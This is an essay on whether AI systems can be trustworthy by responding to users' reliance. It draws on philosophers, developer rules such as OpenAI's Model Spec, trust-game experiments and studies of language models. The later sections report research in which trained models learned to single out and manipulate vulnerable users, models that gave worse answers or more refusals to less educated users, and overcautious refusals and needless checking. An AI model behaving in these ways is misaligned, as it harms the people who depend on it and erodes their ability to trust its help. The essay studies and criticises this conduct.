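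Understanding is a more plausible requirement, since you cannot respond to someone's reliance without some understanding of what they are relying on you for. Pritchard offers three kinds of evidence that generative AI lacks it. These systems learn by imitating human writing. Changing an image in ways no person would notice can make them describe it wrongly. They also invent facts and sources, then usually withdraw them as soon as the user objects. Pritchard thinks a confused speaker would not back down so easily and a liar would stick to the story, and concludes that the system is indifferent to the truth.

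None of this evidence is decisive. Errors that no person would make show that a system works differently from a person, but such a system can still understand something. The study of altered images that Pritchard cites dates from 2019, well before the current language models. Quick retractions could instead occur because training has taught the model to give way to users. That would be a serious fault in something people rely on, but it would not show that the model failed to understand the objection. Pritchard mentions that some researchers dissent from the general consensus against attributing understanding to these systems.

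Pritchard's belief condition also applies only to some kinds of reliance. Suppose the creationist teacher keeps strictly to the syllabus because the pupils are counting on this to pass their exams. The teacher is responding to that reliance, whatever the teacher believes about fossils. Similarly, someone who asks an AI agent to book a train is mainly relying on it to act, not to tell them what it believes.

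### What changes with language models

Pepijn Al and Ryan both restrict the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems that developers build for specific tasks, and their examples fit this restriction. A navigation app takes in a destination, a position and traffic data. Your reliance on it is not among its inputs, so it cannot affect the route, even if your job depends on arriving by nine.

A language model can take in the fact that your job depends on arriving by nine if you tell it. It may restate the point, suggest an earlier train in case of delays and warn you that it cannot see live departures. An AI agent that has been told a colleague is waiting for some of its results can go further by putting those results first in its plan and leaving a note about anything unfinished.

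An AI system's design no longer guarantees that it will behave the same whether or not someone relies on it. Researchers can test whether reliance changes its behaviour, and in what way. A change would not by itself refute the sceptics, because a swindler also adjusts to what you are counting on. If a model takes more care over a child's medicine only because raters liked careful-sounding replies about children, the child's need affects its reply only as a predictor of a high rating.

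Al also observes that blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn will not change the routes it gives you in future. Language models fall between Google Maps and a friend. If you complain to a model, your complaint becomes part of the conversation and can affect every later reply in it. But it does not change the model itself unless the developer later uses it for training. Your next conversation will therefore start without it, unless the assistant stores notes about its users. A friend who has let you down is likely to remember it next month and may treat other people better as a result.

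Pritchard allows that future AI could be trustworthy, but doubts that AI agents will be, because people usually describe them as an extension of generative AI. This doubt is reasonable if generative AI isn't trustworthy because it lacks understanding, since giving it tools will not make it understand. The doubt is less convincing if the problem is that someone's reliance has no way to affect what the system does, because an agent's plans and notes can provide one.

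### Whether taking something as a reason requires experience

Suppose an AI agent regularly registers that people depend on it and does what they need, even when this slows down its other work. Whether it takes their reliance as a reason depends on what that phrase means. On an experiential reading, the agent must be conscious, so that there is something it is like for the agent to see a person's need as a reason. On a functional reading, information about the person's reliance only has to play the right role in determining what the agent does. The information must count in favour of doing what the person is relying on the agent to do, though more important considerations must be able to outweigh it. It should stop counting when the agent learns that the person has made other arrangements, and it must not be a stand-in for something else, such as approval.

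An ordinary thermostat fails the functional test, although a common objection to a functional reading is that it includes far too much, even thermostats. The thermostat responds to the temperature and will heat the house even when it is empty. Adding a sensor that turns on the heating when someone comes home does not help much, because the thermostat then responds to the person's presence but not to what that person is counting on. If a florist is keeping the house cold to preserve the flowers for a wedding, the thermostat will turn on the heating when the florist comes home and ruin the flowers.

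A chatbot programmed to double-check its answer whenever a user types "I'm counting on you" comes a little closer to taking reliance as a reason. But it would miss a user who wrote that they were about to sign a contract based on its answer, and it would also double-check for one who typed the phrase as a joke. A capacity has to cover a range of cases, as McGeer and Pettit point out with their example of catching a ball. A functional reading that requires this range excludes simple tricks without requiring consciousness.

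A functional reading should probably treat dogs as a borderline case. Suppose a guide dog sees a car coming and refuses its owner's command to step off the kerb. The dog does what its owner is counting on it to do despite being told otherwise, which is more than obedience. But it may be following a trained routine about cars, without understanding that its owner's plan to cross the road depends on an assumption about the dog. Jones requires that understanding, while Pepijn Al seems to require less. On the functional reading, they disagree about how rich the response has to be, which is a question of degree.

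A stronger objection is that the functional reading leaves out the justifying role that Jones gives to reasons, since a cause inside a machine is not obviously a justification. A defender can reply that this role shows in a pattern of behaviour. Someone who treats your reliance as justifying an action will mention it when asked why they acted, weigh it against other considerations, and offer an excuse or try to make amends when they fail you. A sceptic can respond that a good enough imitation would show the same pattern. More behaviour of the same kind will not settle this dispute, but evidence about the system's internal workings could narrow it by showing whether information about the user's reliance produces the action.

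Pepijn Al's own account of what trust is for supports the functional reading. If the purpose of trust is to make us less vulnerable by getting others to respond to our dependence on them, then we need them to respond. Experience would matter to the extent that it made the response steadier or more sensitive, as it may well do in people. The functional reading therefore seems better for deciding whether something is reliance-responsive. It is less suited to explaining resentment or forgiveness, and someone who thinks trust is valuable mainly as a relationship between persons has good reason to want more. But that person should conclude that AI systems cannot take part in such relationships, which differs from the conclusion of the sceptical argument.

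### Accounts of trust that require less

Some philosophers reject premise 1 and look for a less demanding idea of trustworthiness. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) describes a dilemma they face. If trust only means having good evidence about performance, a trustworthy AI is hard to distinguish from a reliable one. But if trust depends on motives and goodwill, critics can call the idea of trustworthy AI a category mistake.

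Nguyen avoids the dilemma by treating trust as an unquestioning attitude in the person who trusts. In Nguyen's view, this attitude and cooperation between responsive people both extend our agency by bringing in parts of the outside world. This explains why people who trust their online calendar go to the appointments it lists without questioning them. The account does not conflict with the sceptical argument, because Nguyen keeps trust between agents as a separate form. Someone could be right to stop questioning an AI system entirely, even if the system took no account of their reliance.

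Pritchard, though, thinks that generative AI does not deserve even the trust we give to objects, because such trust requires safety, which means that the thing could not easily fail. Pritchard would call a parachute reliable but unsafe if it opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, nearly fails to open on every jump. Similarly, generative AI usually gives true answers but can easily give a false one, so Pritchard holds that you cannot gain knowledge just by believing its answers. You can still gain knowledge by using it and checking what it tells you.

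The best reason to prefer a safe parachute to a flawed one with the same 99% record is probably that the flawed one's record is a weaker guide to the next jump, when the air may be colder or the pack a little damp. If so, safety depends on how well performance holds up when conditions change, which resembles McGeer and Pettit's durability. This matters for anything people rely on, but a parachute can have it without responding to the parachutist.

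In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2026) treats reliance as the basic relation and trust as a quantity that every case of reliance has to some degree. In Ferrario's example, Bob is a lung specialist who uses an AI system to decide whether X-rays show COVID-19. Bob and his colleagues are equally good at following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. But Bob keeps rereading the documentation and interrupting other doctors for second opinions, and he has asked an engineer to build him a special interface for inspecting the system. Bob trusts the system less than his colleagues do because he puts more effort into monitoring it to get the same results.

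On this account, trust increases as monitoring falls or confidence rises, so even doctors whose hospital requires them to check a system can come to trust it more. A trustworthy system has capabilities, such as accuracy, safety and transparency, that give people reason to rely on it efficiently. Researchers can measure much of this, which is an advantage in a field where, as Ferrario notes, they have used many inconsistent measures of trust. Ferrario also points out that modelling trust in AI on human relationships is a choice that people should defend if they make it.

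Al's account of what trust is for is such a defence, and Ferrario's example does not answer it. Bob's system classifies an X-ray in the same way whether he is about to treat a patient or is testing the system on an old file. Suppose a second system is equally accurate and easy to check, but also takes account of what the doctor will do with the answer. It might point out that a result good enough for a research survey is too uncertain to justify stopping someone's medication. Ferrario's account could count this as another useful capability, but would give it no special importance. Yet it is the most important difference between the two systems for someone who wants to know whether a system can respond to being relied upon.

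In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) asks which concept of trust would be best for us to have, an approach called conceptual engineering. Viehoff thinks the concept should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people act and cooperate as they do, make sense of the feeling of betrayal, and account for distrust. Viehoff compares theories that restrict trust to agents with theories that do not, and finds that neither kind clearly does better, as long as people know which concept they are using.

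In practice people mix the concepts up. Ryan and Al fear that if we call AI systems trustworthy, people will credit them with qualities they lack and companies will find it easier to avoid responsibility. Viehoff accepts that this could happen, but thinks the sceptics have overlooked a problem with their own view. If AI is the wrong sort of thing to trust, it is also the wrong sort of thing to distrust, and all we can do is decline to rely on it. That is little help to someone whose benefits office lets an AI system make its decisions. Viehoff thinks people in this position need to be able to regard the technology with suspicion and even anger, partly because public distrust may push its designers to improve it.

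Viehoff sees some merit in a middle position that Philip Nickel has proposed. On Nickel's view, you trust a system when you give it discretion over something you value and expect it to do what it ought to do, but you blame its designers if it doesn't. This may be a sensible way to talk, but how we use the word "trust" doesn't determine whether a system takes anyone's reliance as a reason.

### Trusting the company instead

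Most of the sceptics think people should direct their trust at the companies that make and use AI. Ryan gives the example of eBay, whose customers rely on its website and algorithms but trust the company to deal with fraud. Developers can be moved by the fact that people depend on them, and we can hold them responsible when they are not. Pepijn Al adds that an institution has to be responsive as well as competent. A hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if it delivered perfect care.

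In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock define an AI system as a complex system spread across the organisation that uses it. They want an account of trustworthiness that includes more than full moral agents but excludes simple tools, and they base it on the way we trust institutions. On their account, an AI system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation in which it is used, and provides public evidence of both. The account covers only systems that help someone decide whether a person qualifies for some benefit or harm, which would include a system that helps a bank decide whether to grant a loan.

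This account works well for a loan. The applicant deals with a bank that has rules, staff and an appeals process, and the software is one part of it. If the software leaves out something important, such as a period of illness that explains a missed payment, the bank can still consider it. Responding to morally important facts is not quite the same as responding to someone's reliance, but an applicant's dependence on a fair decision could well be one of those facts. The account was not designed for an assistant that works for one person, with no loan officer to review the result.

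Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), who all worked at Google, discuss assistants of that kind in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* They argue that users trust both the assistant and its developer, and that this trust is justified only if both are competent and aligned with the user's interests and values. They accept that AI systems have no motives and cannot truly betray anyone, but still think the concept of trust applies because the systems' behaviour is uncertain in ways that make users vulnerable.

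Considering the developer separately can reveal problems that examining the software alone might miss. A user may think of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit their tastes, when the developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay the company. The assistant may be working as intended, but the company has failed to respond to the user's reliance. Conversely, a well-meaning company might train a medical assistant on an internet forum where people with no medical knowledge swap advice, and so produce an assistant that gives persuasive but dangerous advice. Manzini and colleagues therefore want users to have evidence about the design of the assistant, the conduct of the company and the outside bodies that regulate both.

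This is good advice, but a company can respond to its users' reliance only in general terms. If many people ask about medicines, it can test its assistant more thoroughly on that subject, but it cannot know what a particular user is counting on. Suppose you ask an AI agent to move a hospital appointment to the afternoon, having mentioned earlier that your sister is flying in that day to drive you home. The only free afternoon is a day later, after she has left. A good human assistant would see that moving the appointment would defeat the purpose of her trip, and would check with you first. The company doesn't know about your sister's visit, so if anything is going to take your reliance on it into account, it has to be the agent.

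The gap between what a company intends and what its assistant does widens when the assistant has to deal with other people's assistants. Manzini and colleagues describe assistants that compete for the same concert tickets, or try to agree on a restaurant for users with different tastes. Each assistant may have to decide how hard to push for what its own user wants, and a company with customers on both sides cannot settle this by resolving to be loyal to its users. Nguyen makes a related point about old climbing ropes. The manufacturer's good intentions are little help to a climber deciding whether to trust one, because what matters is the wear on that particular rope. An agent that has worked for hours on someone's behalf also has a history its maker did not foresee, made up of the messages it has read and the choices it has made.

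Trust in the company therefore cannot fully replace a responsive system. When you trust an agency to send a carer to your mother's home, you are partly trusting it to send someone who will notice what she needs and act on it. If the shop has run out of what was on her list, the agency's good intentions won't get her lunch unless the carer can do that. The agency should still answer for its carers' mistakes, and Ryan and Al are right to insist that AI companies should answer for their products. But a company can be fully liable for a system that takes its users' reliance into account, just as an employer can be liable for a conscientious employee's mistakes.

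## Whether models behave differently when someone relies on them

A company cannot know what each of its users is counting on, but it can decide how its assistant should respond when a user's reliance shows. OpenAI publishes many of these decisions in its *Model Spec*, a document about how its models should behave. The October 2025 version describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". That wording suggests only reliability, since a good hammer also empowers whoever uses it, but some of the document's rules require more than reliability.

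### What developers want to happen

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise rules for AI agents that the company added in September 2025. An agent should act like a consultant who has agreed the scope of the work with a client, taking only the actions and incurring only the costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly accepted. It should also prefer actions it can reverse and tell the user about any it can't. An agent that followed these rules while moving your hospital appointment would probably check with you before giving up a slot it might not get back, but it could do so without considering that your sister is flying in to drive you home. The same caution applies to every user, which is a sensible way to make agents reliable.

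OpenAI's defaults, which are what a model does when nobody has stated a preference, have a similar purpose. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that they make behaviour predictable across a huge number of users. It adds that as systems become more autonomous, reliability and trust will depend more on broader skills, such as communicating uncertainty, avoiding bad surprises and keeping track of what a person intends over time. Some of these come close to reliance-responsiveness, because whether a surprise is bad depends on what the person was planning. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Its subject is close to Jones's requirement that richly trustworthy people let others know what they can count on them for.

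OpenAI instructs its models to avoid language or behaviour that could contribute to a person's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if the person sees the assistant as a companion. Neither users nor developers can override this instruction, which appears in a section called "Respect real-world ties". According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life.

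The rule covers much less than reliance in the sense of planning on someone's help. Nothing in it tells the assistant to discourage someone from relying on it to check a visa letter by Friday. But when someone has stopped calling their friends and relies on the assistant instead because it is easier to talk to, OpenAI wants the assistant to support their ties to those friends.

Anthropic asks for a similar combination from its Claude models. In *Protecting the well-being of our users*, the company says it wants Claude to respond with empathy to people who seek emotional support, to be honest with them about its limits as an AI, and to consider their wellbeing. In a separate document on user safety, Anthropic says Claude should remain supportive when people express distress and encourage them to contact other people who can help. Its reason is that reducing isolation is critical to getting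 someone through a crisis.

Jones's idea of rich trustworthiness allows for responding to someone's dependence while also discouraging it. A friend who sits up with you after a bereavement and suggests that you also ring your brother has not let you down, but a friend who suggests it only to end the conversation has. Both friends can use the same words, so a test that checks only whether a model recommended talking to other people cannot distinguish real support from an attempt to end the conversation.

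### How far models follow the rules

OpenAI says the Model Spec is partly a target, usually describing intended behaviour up to three months ahead. One reason OpenAI gives for writing explicit rules is that an assistant can use only what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what they will do with the answer. The assistant therefore cannot detect much of the reliance placed on it. The company says its models do not yet fully follow the document, partly because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave in unintended ways in situations unlike its training.

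Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec as a whole. They wrote 596 short conversations covering 225 of its clauses, each with a note on what would count as following the clause. GPT-5 Thinking scored every reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed on 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

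These rates show real improvement, but they provide little evidence about how models respond to reliance. The test averages fewer than three conversations per clause, so even a separate figure for the rules on dependence would be based on only a few replies. Guo and Wolfe also left out situations in which a model acts as an agent, where the rule about an agreed scope of work matters most. The main limitation is that a pass rate only measures how often a model did what OpenAI wanted. Finding out whether the model would have acted differently if nobody had been depending on it requires an experiment that varies the dependence.

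### The trust game

In 1995, Joyce Berg and colleagues introduced what is now a standard experiment in economics for studying how people respond to being relied upon. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) uses a common version. A sender starts with 10 dollars and transfers any amount *x* of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples the transfer, so the receiver gets 3*x*. The receiver then returns any amount *y* from 0 to 3*x*. The sender ends up with 10 − *x* + *y* dollars and the receiver with 3*x* − *y*.

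If the sender transfers all 10 dollars, the receiver gets 30. If the receiver then returns 15, both players are better off than if the sender had kept the money. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender has lost everything. A receiver who cares only about money and will never deal with this sender again has no reason to return any of it. A sender who foresees this will transfer nothing, and the two will end up with 10 dollars between them instead of 30. The sender profits only if *y* is larger than *x*, which means the receiver must return more than a third of what they received.

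The game seems well suited to testing whether models respond to being relied on, because the sender relies on the receiver, the receiver can see this, and the amount returned is easy to measure. A receiver who returns more after a larger transfer may be responding to the sender's greater reliance, but there are several other explanations.

The simplest explanation for larger returns after larger transfers is that there is more money to share. A receiver who always returns half will send back 6 dollars after a transfer of 4 and 15 dollars after a transfer of 10, without considering the sender. Researchers can account for this by measuring the share returned rather than the amount, but the share can also rise for reasons unrelated to reliance. Suppose a receiver wants both players to finish with the same amount. If the sender transfers *x* dollars and gets back *y*, setting 10 − *x* + *y* equal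 to 3*x* − *y* gives *y* = 2*x* − 5. This receiver returns 3 of 12 dollars, or 25%, after a transfer of 4, and 15 of 30, or 50%, after a transfer of 10. The share doubles only because the receiver is evening out the totals, and they would do the same if the money had come from a machine.

A receiver may also want to repay a kindness or, in a game with several rounds, to attract another transfer. Only the second motive is self-interested, but neither requires the receiver to think about what the sender is counting on.

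A transfer is also not clear evidence that the sender is relying on anyone. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people sometimes transfer money even when the receiver cannot return any, which looks more like a gift. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) cites an earlier study in which people sent an average of $6.00 when the receiver could return something and $3.60 when the receiver could not. If the lower figure measures generosity, only about $2.40 of the $6.00 reflects a hope of getting anything back. The receiver cannot tell from the transfer alone how much the sender was counting on getting back.

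To isolate the response to reliance, an experimenter has to separate the effect of what the receiver thinks the sender expects from everything else in the game. Michael Bacharach, Gerardo Guerra and Daniel Zizzo (2007) tried to do this with human players in *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*. They asked senders how confident they were that the receiver would honour their trust, then gave receivers some evidence about the sender's confidence and asked them to estimate it. Receivers who thought the sender was counting on them were more likely to honour that trust. The researchers also tried to separate this effect from the receivers' views of the sender's kindness and need, and from a dislike of unequal payoffs. They called the effect trust responsiveness, and it is the nearest thing in economics to the disposition that Jones, McGeer and Pettit describe.

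The finding is less secure than it looks, because people base their beliefs about others partly on themselves. Someone who already intends to return the money may assume that any sensible sender would expect it. In *Testing guilt aversion*, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2010) tested this by telling receivers what the other player had said they expected. The relation between expectation and return almost vanished. People do respond to being relied upon in ordinary life, but experimenters can easily mistake a receiver's own plans for a response to the sender.

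### Models playing the game

Researchers have given the trust game to language models by describing the rules in the prompt and asking how much money to send or return. In the more relevant studies, the model is the receiver. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), ChatGPT-4 returned 51% of what it could have returned in a game of several rounds. Human players returned 34%, while Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude returned between 17% and 21%. If the experimenter triples the transfer, someone who sent 10 dollars would get back about 15 from ChatGPT-4, about 10 from a person and 5 or 6 from the other two models.

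All of these models are several generations old, so the ranking can't be applied to current systems. The size of the differences still matters, because systems built by broadly similar methods treated the same sender very differently, and a sender who expected one to behave like another would have lost money.

ChatGPT-4's 51% does not show that it was responding to reliance. The figure is very close to an equal split, which text about fairness in its training data often recommends. The study also used a repeated game, in which returning money can earn a player more later. Human receivers who return 15 dollars keep 15 dollars less, so the game tests whether their disposition withstands temptation. A model gives up nothing by returning the money, because the dollars are only words in a prompt. A high return from a model may therefore be weak evidence of what McGeer and Pettit call durability,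 even if the reason for it is a good one.

The role researchers assign to a model can also affect the results. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* used prompts that cast the model as a helpful, a profit-maximising or a risk-seeking assistant, among others. Other studies give the model an invented person's name, gender and address. These results may show how the model plays the assigned character, which may not predict how it behaves outside that role.

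Many of the studies put the model in the sender's position and test whether it trusts others. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, GPT-4, like people, sent more when the receiver could return something. But it sent an average of $6.30 even when the receiver could return nothing, compared with $3.60 for people. Most of its apparent trust may therefore have been a general tendency to give.

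Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, also studied models as the party that relies on others, but with much newer models and no invented characters. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with partners who sometimes fail, and must decide whether to delegate a task, check the partner's work, help or take over. Every scenario has exact probabilities and costs, so the best choice at each of its three stages can be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, while the weakest of the seven models did so in 56.5%. Excessive checking was among the most common faults. In 32 scenarios where testing a partner cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 ran the test in 29.

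These results matter to anyone who wants one AI agent to supervise another. They leave open whether a model does what someone relies on it to do, because a successful swindler also needs to judge well whom to rely on. Chu and Huang do show that some models can follow how one party's plan depends on another's conduct. Jones requires this kind of understanding, and also requires that it give the trusted party a reason to do what the other person is relying on them to do.

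These studies of models measure generosity, caution and skill at prediction. None tracks what the receiver thinks the sender is counting on, as Bacharach and colleagues did with people. A model that responded fully to reliance could therefore get the same score as one that always split the money equally.

### Telling a model that the answer matters

A user can also tell a model that they are relying on it. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), Cheng Li and colleagues tested the effect of ending prompts with an emotional appeal, such as a statement that the answer is very important to the user's career. They called the technique EmotionPrompt. Across 45 tasks and six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, the appeals improved performance by 8% on one set of tasks and by 115% on a harder set. In a further study, 106 people rated replies to open-ended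 questions, and the appeals improved the ratings by an average of 10.9%.

These are relative improvements, which can make a small change look large. A model that goes from 4% of answers right to 8.6% has improved by 115% but still gets more than nine in ten wrong. More importantly, many of the appeals had nothing to do with reliance. Some were general encouragement, such as telling the model to believe in its abilities. If encouragement works as well as a statement of need, the need is probably not what improves the answers.

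The effect has not held up well as a general rule. In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested tips and threats, which many users believed would make models try harder. They asked models two sets of difficult questions, one in graduate-level science, and repeated each question many times to average out chance. *Prompting Science Report 3* concludes that offering a model money or threatening it generally made no significant difference to its overall score, although results on individual questions rose or fell unpredictably. The group's first report that year found much the same for politeness.

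The Wharton result is good evidence against the popular trick of tipping or threatening a model, but it bears only indirectly on reliance. A tip or a threat offers the model a payoff without giving it any information about what the user will do with the answer. In Jones's terms, the experiment tests whether the model responds to what expectations can be a marker for. Tips might make no difference because nothing at stake affects how the model works, because it already works as well as it can for every user, or because it has learned that such promises are not kept.

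Exam questions are also a poor way to test for a response to reliance, because they allow only one kind of response. A friend who doesn't know enough chemistry can't answer a hard chemistry question just because you tell them your job depends on it. But a good friend will tell you they aren't sure, look the answer up if they can, or ask what you intend to do with it. A test that records only whether they chose the right letter would show no effect of your reliance, even if they responded to it in these ways.

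Merely saying that a question is important also leaves out most of what a responsive agent needs to know. If someone asks whether a sentence is sarcastic and adds that the answer matters to their career, the message shows no plan that a wrong answer would upset. But when a parent writes that their child has a fever, the pharmacy is closed and they are about to give a dose from an old bottle, they have told the model what they are relying on it for. The model can then, for example, ask the child's weight and whether the bottle is in date, which would be pointless if the user were a student revising for an exam.

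If a model did all this for the parent but not for the student, it would show the pattern expected of a system that responds to being relied upon, though the pattern could have other causes. People often reply carefully to written appeals for urgent help, and a model trained to continue text may have learned that association, or raters may have rewarded it. Still, a merely reliable system need not show this pattern, and neither EmotionPrompt nor the Wharton reports looked for it.

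### Users who depend more on the answer

Some people depend on a model more than others because they have no one else to ask. *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*, an article from the University of Michigan, describes Anthropic's analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, including on immigration routes, medication doses, infant care and credit card debt. Some users told Claude they were asking an AI because they could not afford a professional. An assistant that responds to being relied upon would be at least as careful with these users as with someone who also planned to ask their lawyer.

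In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara (2024) found that language models tended to give worse answers to users with less education or weaker English. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model factual questions, each preceded by a short user biography that varied in education, command of English and country of origin. Some of the models also did worse for users from outside the United States. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of the questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when it saw no biography.

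The biographies did not say that anyone was going to act on the answers, so the experiment varied who was asking, not how much they relied on the model. The models date from early 2024, and their successors may do better. Still, the result shows that models adjust to what they can tell about a user, and that this can mean worse answers for the people least able to notice a mistake. The most likely explanation is imitation, since people with little education often get worse answers from other people too. A system that reproduces this pattern detects a sign of dependence but does not respond to it with more care.

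Training can also teach a model to exploit such signs. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Most of these users gave good ratings only to good behaviour, but a few also rewarded replies that manipulated them. In a simulated therapy session, for example, such a user might give a high rating to a reply that encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

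This laboratory demonstration shows that a model can recognise vulnerability without responding to it well. The trained models identified which users were susceptible and used this only to raise their own ratings. A test that sampled users at random would have found good behaviour at least 98 times out of 100, and on Gambetta's view such a model would look highly trustworthy to anyone who didn't know whether they were in the susceptible group. The demonstration used simulated people and a training method that rewarded the fault directly, so it does not show that any public assistant behaves the same way.

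Real users can also approve of conversations that harm them. *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, an article in The Decoder, reports on Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In rare cases, the conversations undermined users' ability to make their own decisions, and those users at first rated them positively. Anthropic found the help productive in most conversations about personal questions. But users relied on the model most in the rare harmful cases, where a high rating is least informative.

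This makes an earlier finding harder to interpret. Anthropic studied conversations in which people came to Claude for advice, coaching, counselling or company, and found that their mood usually became more positive as the conversation went on. It took this as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations, mostly for safety reasons, such as refusing to give dangerous weight-loss advice. A good counsellor might well get both results, since most people who ask for advice are not asking for anything harmful, but so might an assistant that agreed with nearly everyone and made them feel better briefly. Users' mood at the end of a conversation is not enough to tell these apart, because they may have been relying on Claude to help them make a good decision, and the results of that decision may not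 be clear until later.

OpenAI has tried to measure dependence more directly. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 and then reported that replies falling short of its desired behaviour had dropped by 65% to 80%. It based these figures on reviews by clinicians and its own tests, including one for replies that might reinforce unhealthy dependence. The drop is large, but the percentages don't show how common the bad replies were before the change. If 10 replies in 100 fell short before, between 2 and 3.5 would still fall short afterwards.

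The test also counts only replies that draw someone further into an unhealthy attachment. It does not count the opposite failure, in which an assistant treats ordinary reliance as unhealthy and, for example, tells someone who needs help with a difficult letter to their landlord to talk to a friend instead. A model that became distant with every lonely user would score better because it fostered less dependence, even though some of those users had been right to rely on it.

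## Accounts based on commitments and obligations

Trust games and emotional prompts have not shown whether any model responds to being relied upon. Some accounts of trustworthiness don't require this response. On these accounts, a trustworthy party must do what it has committed to do, or what it ought to do, but may do so for any reason. If one of them is right, an AI system could be more than reliable without ever treating someone's reliance as a reason to act.

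### Keeping and avoiding commitments

In *How to be trustworthy*, Hawley (2019) defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. On this view, you trust someone to do something if you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to meet it. You distrust them if you believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. If they have no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate.

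The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives Hawley's main example. A colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because they are bad at judging quantities, and you eat the leftovers. If they bring the right amount one day, you go hungry but have no grounds for complaint. Now suppose that you enjoy eating together, the colleague tells you what they plan to bring tomorrow, and you say how much you are looking forward to it. If they then bring nothing for you, you could reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology. The colleague may like you equally well in both versions, but only in the second is there a commitment you can hold them to.

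Commitments in this sense can be trivial or unwelcome, and many come from a person's role or from social convention. They are not states of mind. Lewendon-Evans, in a review of *How To Be Trustworthy*, points out that someone who has accepted a party invitation is still committed to going even if they can no longer be bothered to leave the house.

Hawley rejects accounts based on goodwill because they give the wrong results about distrust. Lewendon-Evans quotes a case in which an honourable person campaigns to have you imprisoned for crimes you really committed. They bear you ill will and you can't rely on them for help, but you need not distrust them, because they are open about what they are doing. A cheat, however, deserves distrust even if they wish nobody harm. This is a good argument against goodwill accounts but a much weaker one against Jones's, because you are not relying on the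 campaigner for anything, so they have no reliance to respond to, while the cheat ignores other people's reliance on them.

In *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, Tallant (2022) gives a counterexample to Hawley's definition of trust. Elizabeth has ordered food for an important work dinner when a friend texts her that the company is well-meaning but hopeless. It is too late to arrange anything else, so she keeps relying on the company, and she still believes it is committed to delivering on time. Hawley's definition implies that she trusts it, but she clearly doesn't. Tallant concludes that trust also requires believing that the other party would meet the commitment. People who ask a model for advice because they can't afford a professional may, like Elizabeth, rely on it without trusting it.

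People can avoid unfulfilled commitments by keeping the ones they have and by not taking on ones they can't keep. Hawley (2015), in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, describes a nice person who can't say no, takes on too much, and then misses deadlines or does a slapdash job. Another nice person overestimates their skills. Both are untrustworthy, even though neither is dishonest.

Declining a request, or agreeing to only part of it, can therefore be trustworthy. If someone asks an AI agent to reconcile a year's accounts by morning and it can do only three months properly, it should say so. Hawley holds that to assert something is to promise to speak truthfully, and to keep or break that promise at the same moment, so the same applies to speech. A model that confidently answers a question beyond its knowledge is like someone who takes on too much work, while one that says it is unsure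 has promised less.

One worry is that the safest policy would be never to commit to anything. Hawley accepts that trustworthiness can make people ungenerous, and describes an opposite vice of over-caution in people who only ever offer to *try* to meet a deadline. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) press the worry as an objection, using the example of a self-driving car that will not commit to taking you to City Hall, or to anything else. The car has no unfulfilled commitments, but they think it is less trustworthy than one that accepts the journey and sometimes fails.

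Hawley's defenders could reply that the car is useless rather than untrustworthy, just as a taxi driver who declines to take you hasn't let you down. This seems right if we consider the car alone. But someone sold it as a self-driving car, and if that sale created a commitment, every refusal to drive breaks that commitment. It is harder to say whether the commitment belongs to the car or to the seller.

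### Obligations that come from a function

People have some obligations that they never committed to. In another of Hawley's cases, which Tallant discusses, you meet an armed stranger in a lawless Wild West desert. The stranger ought not to shoot you but has never committed to that, so Hawley thinks that letting you live would not show trustworthiness. Simion and Kelp instead define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, whatever their source. On their account, trustworthiness comes in degrees, and the context determines which obligations count. Parents who call George a trustworthy babysitter mean that he watches and feeds the children, not that he repays his debts.

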